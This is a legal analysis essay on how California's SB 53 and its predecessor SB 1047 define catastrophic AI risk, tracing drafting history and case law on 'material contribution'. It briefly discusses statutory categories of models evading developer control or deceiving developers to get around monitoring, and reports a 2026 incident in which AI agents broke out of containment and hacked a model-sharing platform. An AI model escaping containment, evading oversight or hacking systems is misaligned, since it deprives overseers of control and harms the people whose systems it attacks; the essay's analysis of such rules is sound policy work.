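# How frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk: "materially contribute" and "no meaningful human oversight"

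## What the laws say and what depends on the two phrases

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires companies that build the largest AI models to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise the alarm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (California Legislative Analyst's Office). New York and Illinois have enacted closely matching laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in the other two states.

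Most of the duties under SB 53 depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk," and its definition depends on two phrases. A risk counts only if the developer's work with its model would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous property loss. For cyberattacks and certain crimes, it counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." No court appears to have interpreted either phrase in any of the three statutes. How much a company has to assess and report ranges from very little, if it reads the phrases narrowly, to a great deal, if it reads them broadly.

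### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the definitions to section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. A "foundation model" is an AI model with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It becomes a "frontier model" when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training, such as the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

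A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing shortly before the law passed. Legislators wrote in their findings that they kept the coverage narrow to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

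### The definition, piece by piece

A catastrophic risk must be "a foreseeable and material risk." The word "foreseeable" excludes risks that nobody could have anticipated. The code does not specify whose foresight matters. A court would probably start with the standard from ordinary negligence law, which is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected.

The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Only "deploy" is defined, roughly as making the model available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or testing it. The other three words also cover models the public has never used. "Storage" matters if thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a poorly secured server, and "use" matters if a company runs a powerful model only internally.

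Those activities must then carry a "material risk" that they "will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to" a large number of people, or to a very large loss of property. "Material" describes how big the risk is, and "materially" describes how much of the harm traces back to the developer and its model. A catastrophic risk needs both a real chance of harm and a real share in causing it. If engineers put the chance that their model will design a working weapon from start to finish at one in ten billion, the risk is negligible, even though the model's share of the harm would be enormous. If a group is nearly certain to carry out an attack and uses the model only to correct the spelling in its shopping list, the risk of an attack is large but the model's share is trivial. The Legislature defined twelve terms in this part of the code, but "material" is not among them.

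Strictly, the test is whether the developer's activity materially contributes, though people usually shorten it to whether the *model* does. The difference rarely matters, but it might in a case of stolen weights, where the developer's careless storage helped a thief who did everything else.

The casualty threshold is "more than 50 people," which most naturally counts deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. The property threshold is more than $1 billion in damage or loss. Property can be "tangible or intangible," which would seem to include wiped databases as well as wrecked buildings, but a separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a $5 billion fall in the value of a company's shares after a hack would not count. In December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that wrote the analysis,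 introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the casualty threshold to one death or serious injury, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). *RTFB* (2026), commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the bill's text, notes that it would also cut the computing threshold to 10^25.

All the harm must come from "a single incident." The grammar of the code leaves some doubt about whether those words apply only to the property damage or also to the deaths, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied them to both. If a model ran 2,000 separate frauds over a year, with no human watching, and took $1 million in each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The state could argue that one model running one continuing scheme is one incident. The code doesn't settle the question, and insurers and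 their customers have fought for decades over what counts as one "occurrence." A computer worm that shuts down 500 hospitals in one night is an easier case because it looks like a single incident, even though the deaths happen in 500 places.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
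- engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," where that conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the list as a set of capabilities that once required expert knowledge. In its example, a search engine might point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine those facts and guide that person through making such a pathogen.

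The human-oversight clause applies only to cyberattacks and crimes. If a terrorist supervises a model's every answer about a biological weapon, the risk still counts. But if a gang closely directs a model through an attack on a water system, the attack falls outside the clause however many people die, unless the model also escapes someone's control. This result seems odd, but it makes more sense if legislators were worried about machines acting alone and thought existing criminal law should deal with hackers who use a model as a tool.

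The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model and some other program cause together, provided the model "did not materially contribute" to it. The main definition already requires a material contribution, but courts generally try to read every clause as having some effect, and this one applies the test to the model itself as well as to the developer's activity. If a utility builds a frontier model into its control room and a bug in the utility's own software blacks out a city, the developer can clearly rely on this exclusion.

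### Does a material contribution have to make the difference?

Lawyers call something a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a man leaves his bath running and floods the apartment below. The neighbor's ceiling would have stayed dry if he had turned off the tap, so the running bath is a but-for cause. Now suppose a pipe in the same wall also burst and would have soaked the ceiling by itself. The bath is no longer a but-for cause, but a lot of bathwater still came through the ceiling, and many people would be inclined to say that the bath materially contributed to the damage.

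AI models will often contribute to harm that might have happened without them. An attacker who learned a technique from a chatbot could perhaps have learned it from a textbook, a forum or a friend. The public-information exclusion deals with some of these cases, but it covers only information, and much of the help a model offers is of other kinds. SB 53 does not settle whether a contribution can be material when the harm would have happened anyway.

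The Act's retaliation provision gives weak support to reading "materially contribute" broadly, without a but-for test. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the protected disclosure was "a contributing factor" in the employer's action. The developer can then avoid liability by proving that the action "would have occurred for legitimate, independent reasons even if" the employee had not made the disclosure, which is an explicit but-for test. The definition of catastrophic risk has no such language, so one could argue that legislators knew how to write a but-for test and chose not to write one there. But the retaliation wording follows California's older whistleblower law almost word for word, which suggests that legislators copied it rather than intended a careful contrast. The Act also directs courts to construe it "liberally" to carry out its purposes, which slightly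 favors the broader reading too.

### What developers have to do

| Duty | Who owes it | Where "catastrophic risk" comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them and limits the danger |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add more | The extra part summarizes the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
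| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company runs itself, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, the ban extends to statements about their frameworks | The term fixes which statements the ban reaches |
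| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who disclose a danger | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous internal channel | The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, unless the employee is disclosing a breach of the Act |

For a developer below the revenue line, the transparency report covers only a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code and have their own copy of the definition of catastrophic risk. That copy refers to foundation models, which removes the computing threshold for the model and makes these rules slightly wider than the rest. But they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

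A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online walkthrough of the law, argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk, since silence can never be false. Another replied that large developers can't stay silent because they have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. That is true for those documents, but as the critic pointed out, companies can still avoid the subject in podcasts and blog posts. The Act does, however, exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

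A large frontier developer that breaks these publishing, reporting or honesty rules, or departs from its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill capped the penalty at $10 million. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they have several of the same duties, so a small developer that fails to report an incident seems to face no fine under it.

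### Before the harm and after it

None of these penalties is for the harm itself. If a model helped someone kill a thousand people, its developer would owe California nothing under SB 53 as long as it had published a framework, followed it, told the truth about it and reported the attack on time. Victims could still sue under ordinary injury law, because the Act leaves existing remedies in place. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) call this move away from liability deliberate. They quote State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, contrasting it with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. They approve of the choice because they think liability works largely through insurers, who have too little data on AI disasters to price the risk or push companies toward safer practice. Mandatory reporting at least begins to collect that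 data.

People therefore mostly apply the words "materially contribute" before anything has gone wrong. Typically, a company's safety team has a new model and a set of test results, and is trying to decide whether the model could play a material part in some future disaster. A court in an injury case instead looks back at one event, with one attacker and perhaps a record of the conversations.

The same evidence can support different answers to the two questions. Suppose that out of 1,000 amateurs who try to make some weapon, 50 would succeed without a model and 100 would succeed with one. For the safety team, the model doubles the danger, which would be hard to call immaterial. But if the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, 50 of the 100 successes would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference for any one amateur who used it and succeeded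 is then exactly one half, so a plaintiff who has to show that it more likely than not made the difference would narrowly fail.

SB 53 does have one place where the definition looks backward, and it is the duty to report. The code lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
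2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

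The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require only one injured person, and neither depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The deception category requires no injury, but someone has to judge whether the deception shows a material increase in that risk. Under the "materialization" category, the developer has to apply the whole definition again, this time to an actual event.

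The wording leaves unclear whether a catastrophic risk has materialized when an attack that could have killed thousands kills 20. On the stricter reading it hasn't, because the risk was of more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading it has, because the dangerous event happened and caused some harm, which is all the words literally require. A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable by definition, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen may not have been a catastrophic risk at all.

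The list of reportable incidents mostly leaves out financial harm. A rogue model could do $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, and its developer might have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived it in the way the code describes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's position was that the episode did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Bauer-Kahan's office says only that it is unclear whether it did.

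A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, through an online portal described in the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Each report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the developer has to put its interpretation of the statute in writing. Those interpretations stay confidential because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymous, combined information.

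## From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute": how California's wording changed

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. His first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. It covered many of the same disasters as SB 53, but defined a "critical harm" as one "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. By July 2025, SB 53 instead described the link between model and harm as "materially contribute." No committee analysis explains the change, so the evidence of what legislators meant comes mostly from the drafts.

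### SB 1047's test of causation

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, describes duties that at first depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability." A model had one if people could use it to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model." To make this comparison, a developer would have estimated how much harder it would be for the same attacker to cause the harm without the model. A model could meet the test even if the attack was still possible without it.

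That comparison was missing from the bill's main terms by June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) summarized the danger as an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm." By August legislators had put "materially" in front of "enable." The final bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
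- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

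SB 1047 didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass." It barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling any of these harms. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30 percent for repeat offenses, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's causal wording therefore helped determine whether a company could release its model, while the wording in SB 53 mostly affects what a company has to assess and report.

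### The but-for reading

SB 1047 also listed exclusions. One dealt with information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and another with harm from a model combined with other software. A third excluded harms "not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, predicts that judges applying this third exclusion would in many cases use a but-for test, asking whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer.

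The guide has no legal authority. Its reading, that every harm had to pass a but-for test, may still be consistent with the bill's use of two verbs. Perhaps a model *causes* a harm when it acts by itself and *enables* one when it gives a person the means. The cyberattack category has the same pairing, since it covers a model that conducts an attack and a model that gives instructions for one. On that view, "materially enabled" adds something to "caused," and a but-for test could apply to both.

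A strict but-for test would have worked well enough while one company was far ahead of the rest, but judges would have needed another test once several had caught up. Suppose two companies release models that can each guide an amateur through the same attack, and the amateur picks the first. If the first company had held its model back, the amateur would have used the second. Neither release is a but-for cause, so neither company would have enabled the harm, even though it wouldn't have happened if both had held back. On this reading, the bill would have grown weaker as more companies reached the same level of capability. Its drafters seem to have noticed this problem for information, because the public-information exclusion didn't count other covered models as public sources.

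### The objections and the veto

Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. Critics feared that the bill would create a state licensing system, impose ruinous costs on startups and require a permanent kill switch inside open-source models. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that the bill had generated a good deal of "misconception." The committee replied that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and that developers needed a shutdown capability only for copies they controlled.

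In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. None of these reasons concerned the words "materially enabled," so the veto is little evidence that "materially contribute" was meant to fix a fault in them.

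After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. It advised legislators to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology, such as a search engine, already makes possible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, quotes this advice and then introduces the definition of catastrophic risk with the words "To that end." This is probably the best evidence in the drafting record for reading "materially contribute" as a comparison with what attackers could already do, much like the test in the March 2024 text. But the committee was describing the whole definition, including its high thresholds and its list of dangerous acts, and didn't say that the word "contribute" made the comparison.

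### SB 53 from July to September 2025

The definition changed a good deal over the two bills, as the main versions show:

| Version | Link between model and harm | Size of harm | Human role, for crimes by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "significantly more difficult to cause without" the model | Mass casualties from weapons, or $500 million in other cases | Model acts "autonomously" |
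| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties or $500 million | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | "materially contribute" | More than 100 people or $1 billion | "limited human intervention" |
| SB 53 as enacted | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

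The July 8 text required the harm to involve a "dangerous capability," a separate term for a model's capacity to do certain things. One was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack," with no condition about human involvement. The definition had no exclusions. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at length why it wanted audits and faster reporting but gave no reason for the lower figure.

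Industry objections continued in August with a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. *Senate Bill 53* (2025) called the "materially contribute" test "overly broad" and said that it "may be indeterminable." The letter also objected to the words "assist in" a cyberattack and to a duty to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights. It gave the example of an employee who briefly gets access through a clerical error and changes nothing.

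By September 5 legislators had rewritten much of the definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." They folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk," so the definition now depended on what a model did in an incident rather than what it was capable of. They also added the rule on equity losses and the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and combined software. They kept "materially contribute." They may have considered the complaint about that phrase and rejected it, or they may have thought that the new exclusions answered it.

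The July version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," while the enacted text counts only harm from "a single incident." The July wording would easily have covered the model that ran 2,000 separate frauds. If the state now argued that those frauds were a single incident, it would be asking a court to restore words that legislators removed.

The July text covered cyberattacks carried out under close human supervision. In the September rewrite, legislators deleted "assist in" and put cyberattacks under the same no-oversight condition as crimes, so closely supervised cyberattacks fall outside the human-oversight clause. The committee described the narrowing as a response to opponents, so the gap may be a result of compromise rather than a deliberate choice to target machines acting alone.

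The duty to report incidents also shrank. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was harmed, any loss of control that damaged only property, and any use of deceptive techniques by a model against its developer outside a test. It would also have required a report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The final law added the conditions about injury and increased risk and dropped the threshold reports. However, the whistleblower chapter of the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has its own list of incidents, which still includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

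### Is "contribute" weaker than "enable"?

In ordinary English, "contribute" seems to be broader than "enable". To enable something is to make it possible, while to contribute is to supply a part. Suppose an experienced chemist could make a nerve agent alone in a year and, with a model's help, does it in eight months. It would be odd to say that the model enabled the weapon, since the chemist could already make one. But the model did contribute, and saving four months of expert work is arguably a material contribution. It is hard to think of a case where a model enables an attack without contributing to it, because anything that makes an attack possible also contributes to it.

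The word "materially" narrows this gap. To "materially enable" an attack might only mean to make it much easier, and on that reading the chemist's model might still qualify.

SB 1047 has a better clue, because it used both words in one sentence. Its combined-software exclusion applied if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other program's ability to "cause or materially enable the harm." Courts usually presume that different words in the same provision have different meanings. Here "enable" describes the whole system's role in the harm, and "contribute" describes one component's role in the system. SB 53 uses "contribute" as its main test, which suggests a lower bar.

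However, people who worked with SB 53 don't seem to have noticed any difference. The synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A client note from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), replaces "materially contribute" with "could cause." These are summaries, which people usually draft less carefully than statutes. Still, a company that relied on Goodwin's note might leave out of its assessment every case in which its model would play a part in a disaster without being *the* cause.

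Another possible explanation is that the drafters were only simplifying the wording. SB 1047 needed two verbs to cover models that do harm directly and models that help people do it, and "contribute" covers both. The new wording is probably still better read as setting a lower bar. A lower bar also suits a disclosure law, since it's easier to justify making a company write about a model's partial role in harm than to justify forbidding the model's release because of that role.

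### Models that other people modify

A developer who releases a model's weights can't control whether others train the model further, remove its safeguards or build it into another product. Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, a model's hazardous capabilities included those that would appear only after outside experts had modified it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the final bill, a developer remained responsible for most copies and modified versions, but anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model.

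SB 53 has no such handover. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wanted the bill to clarify that a developer's duties don't extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties," and warned that accountability would otherwise be "muddled."

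Legislators didn't add the rule, and parts of the enacted text suggest the opposite. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software," so the developer has to consider the risks of letting strangers modify it. Whoever modifies the model will usually have no obligations under the law. For example, a startup that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's model falls far below the computing threshold for a frontier developer.

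Without that rule, the outcome depends on the terms "foreseeable" and "materially contribute." If the startup only removes the safeguards and a customer then uses the model to make a weapon, the original developer supplied nearly all the dangerous knowledge and could easily have foreseen that someone would remove them. If the startup instead teaches the model hacking skills it never had, the original developer contributed less, and its contribution was harder to foresee.

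California legislators mentioned people who modify AI in another law that year. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant can still present evidence about causation and other people's fault. Legislators seem to have known how to include modifiers in a statute, but they left them out of SB 53.

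### Harm "in combination with other software"

The combined-software exclusion applies if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm," which seems only to repeat the main definition. Courts usually presume that every clause adds something to a law's meaning, a principle called the *canon against surplusage*. But legislators sometimes repeat themselves to be safe, and a court could decide that they did so here.

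The drafting history makes it plausible that SB 53's main test and its exclusion became nearly identical by accident. In SB 1047, the exclusion depended on whether the model contributed to *the other software's ability* to do harm. SB 53's drafters shortened that to a contribution "to the harm" and also made contribution the main test.

Even so, because the clause depends only on what the model did, not on everything the developer did, it could matter for AI agents, which often combine several models with ordinary programs. Suppose a company sells an agent containing its own frontier model, a small model from another firm and a network tool, and carelessly leaves in the tool a master password to thousands of customers' machines. The frontier model, with nobody watching, tries to break into a hospital chain and fails. The small model then finds the password and uses it to shut the hospitals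 down, and patients die. The main definition may well be satisfied, because the company's deployment arguably contributed a great deal to the deaths and its frontier model was engaged in a cyberattack at the time. But the exclusion would apply, because the frontier model added nothing to the harm.

The clause also implies that a model can be part of a combination that causes harm without materially contributing to it. Suppose an agent can't start until the model has written a one-line greeting, and then other programs carry out an attack. The greeting is a but-for cause of the attack, but few people would call it material. So being a but-for cause isn't enough. The retaliation provision weakly suggests that it isn't necessary either. If both inferences are right, "materially contribute" mainly refers to how large a part the model played.

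This encourages a court to look at each component separately. A frontier model that breaks an attack into 400 tasks and hands them to other programs has surely contributed to it, while one that only translates the progress reports has not. If the model writes a script that does the damage, the script may be "other software," but the model contributed by writing it. SB 1047 specified that other software included "other models," and SB 53 doesn't, so someone could argue that a second model falls outside the exclusion. That reading seems strained, since models are software in any ordinary sense.

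Assessing materiality component by component could leave no company responsible. If ten companies' models each did a tenth of the work in an attack, every company could call its share immaterial, and none would have a catastrophic risk to report. A court could avoid that result by holding that a tenth of the work in a mass killing is material, which seems a plausible reading.

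## What courts have meant by "material contribution": factory dust, asbestos and a roommate website

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute," so a judge would probably look at how courts have used those words and similar ones in other cases. Most of those are injury claims, but a few concern websites that lose their legal immunity or companies accused of helping terrorists. The tests differ, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same attack.

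Suppose a man wants to release a poisonous chemical in a crowded hall. He can carry out four of the five steps in his plan alone, but he doesn't know how to make the chemical. He follows instructions that a frontier model wrote for him, and 60 people die.

### Dust in a Scottish foundry

The best-known use of the phrase is in *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. John Wardlaw worked for eight years at a steel foundry in Leith and developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing in silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer wasn't to blame for it because nobody at the time knew how to contain it. The employer was to blame only for the rest, which came from swing grinders whose dust-extraction pipes it had let clog.

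Lord Reid reasoned that the disease came from all the dust together, so Wardlaw only had to show that the grinders had "materially contributed" to it. A Scottish judge who would have ruled against Wardlaw had instead asked which source was more likely to have caused the disease, and the obvious answer was the hammers. Lord Reid thought this was the wrong question. In his view, any contribution was material unless it was too small to count legally, and he saw no category in between. Wardlaw kept his £2,000 in damages even though the dust from the grinders would not have been enough to make him ill by itself, as a judge pointed out in the House of Lords' *McGhee v National Coal Board*.

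The model's contribution easily meets this test. If anything, it is clearer than the grinders' contribution. Wardlaw might still have fallen ill with a little less dust in the air, but the man has no weapon unless he completes all five steps.

Someone who can only list possible causes can't rely on *Bonnington*. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, explained why in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016). A hospital was slow to scan Kamal Williams, who had appendicitis, and so delayed his operation by at least two hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile an infection spread and injured his heart and lungs. The judges held that the delay had materially contributed to the injury, because the infection was a single process that kept getting worse. They contrasted this with *Wilsher*, a case from the 1980s in which a hospital gave a premature baby too much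 oxygen, one of several possible causes of the eye disease the baby developed. The House of Lords held that adding one more possible cause didn't prove that the hospital had caused the harm, and it ordered a new trial on that question.

The outcome in the chemical attack example would therefore depend heavily on the evidence. Suppose the police find three sets of instructions in the attacker's home, one from the model, one from another company's model and one from a former colleague, and can't tell which he used. The case then resembles *Wilsher*, and the developer could argue that its model is only one of several possible sources. If the chemical has a flaw that only the model's instructions would have produced, the developer loses that argument.

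British judges still disagree about whether a material contribution has to be a but-for cause. In *Williams*, the Privy Council thought that a leading case on material contribution had not departed from the but-for test. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), the English Court of Appeal treated material contribution as an exception to that test. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note on the case, criticizes the judges for dismissing attempts to reconcile the two. Foster (2023) also wants to reconcile them, in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for'*. A California judge who looked to British cases on this question therefore wouldn't find a settled answer.

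*Holmes* also casts some doubt on how low Lord Reid's bar is. A man who had worked with an industrial solvent developed Parkinson's disease. One of the judges imagined a patient who has 100 units of one kind of nerve cell and falls ill after losing 70. It would be easy to call the solvent's contribution material if it had destroyed 35 of those 70, but the judge thought the answer was less obvious if it had destroyed only one. The claim failed because no evidence showed how many units, if any, the solvent had destroyed. According to the ICLR report of the case, anyone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it.

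Other recent claimants have struggled too. Families who sued over Covid deaths in care homes lost even though the court assumed the disease might depend on the dose, according to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. In *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira*, relatives of a psychiatric patient who took his own life sued his psychiatrist. The trial judge saw no need to consider material contribution because he had enough evidence to answer the but-for question directly, and the Solicitors Journal reports that the relatives lost in the Court of Appeal. AI companies often keep logs of conversations, so a court might also be able to answer that question directly in a case about a model.

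### California's substantial-factor test

California courts don't have to follow British decisions, and in injury cases they usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the Supreme Court of California considered the death of Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who couldn't swim and drowned in a lake after a 14-year-old friend rocked their paddleboard and it tipped over. The jury found the friend and his parents negligent but found that their negligence hadn't caused the death. The trial judge had given the jurors an instruction that defined "proximate cause" partly in but-for terms.

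The court thought this verdict made no sense and blamed the instruction. Jurors had probably focused on the cause closest in time to the death, the boy's inability to swim. The court cited an experiment in which 23 percent of people misunderstood "proximate cause," some thinking it meant "approximate cause." It told trial judges to use the substantial-factor test instead.

The two tests usually give the same answer, but the court endorsed a list of situations in which the substantial-factor test works better: when two causes are each enough to produce the harm, when something similar but not identical would have happened anyway, and when a contribution is real but tiny, like a lighted match thrown into a forest fire. The court also quoted an earlier decision that described a cause as "a material element and a substantial factor," which gives a California judge some basis for reading "materially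 contribute" as another way of saying "substantial factor."

Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003) gives the current jury instruction. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be "more than a remote or trivial factor." A judge can add that conduct is not a substantial factor "if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct."

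In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the Supreme Court of California set a threshold about as low as Lord Reid's. It said the substantial-factor standard requires only that a contribution be "more than negligible or theoretical." Charles Rutherford had worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where a colleague compared the asbestos dust below decks to a "Texas dust storm." He also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for 30 years or more, and he died of lung cancer. The jury assigned 1.2 percent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, which had made one of the insulation products at the yard.

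The court also relaxed the proof required of asbestos plaintiffs. Because no scientist can identify the fiber that started a cancer, they could prove that a product was a substantial factor in their *risk* of cancer. But the court refused to make companies disprove causation. It distinguished *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and a single pellet hit his eye. Each hunter in that case had to prove that the pellet wasn't his, because otherwise the victim would have had no remedy. Later courts have mostly kept such relaxed rules for asbestos. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a California ruling that upheld a $12 million award over talc after jurors received an instruction based on *Rutherford*, but that case also concerned asbestos-like fibers. The UK Supreme Court likewise calls Britain's rule on a "material increase in risk" a special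 rule, created because of unusual features of mesothelioma, another asbestos cancer.

If the police can't tell which of three sets of instructions the attacker used, the victims of the chemical attack could try to extend these rules. They might argue that each source added to the risk, or that each should have to prove its instructions weren't used. I doubt either argument would succeed. The uncertainty in *Rutherford* came from biology and nobody could have resolved it, but an attacker usually leaves evidence such as messages, purchases and notes. The rule in *Summers* depended on everyone who might be responsible being in court and equally at fault, which is unlikely with two AI companies and a former colleague.

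If the attacker clearly used the model's instructions and had no other source, the model was a substantial factor. Now suppose a friend with a chemistry degree had offered to write the same instructions, and the attacker would have accepted if the model had refused. The same 60 people would have died without the model. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that the but-for test still applies unless independent causes were each enough to bring about the harm. The friend never wrote anything, so the exception doesn't clearly apply, and the developer has a good argument that its model wasn't a substantial factor. That argument is weaker if an attack using the friend's instructions would have killed only 20 people.

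The victims have a better chance under *Bonnington*. Lord Reid considered the dust that had actually reached Wardlaw's lungs, and by the same reasoning a court would consider the instructions the attacker actually followed.

### A roommate website

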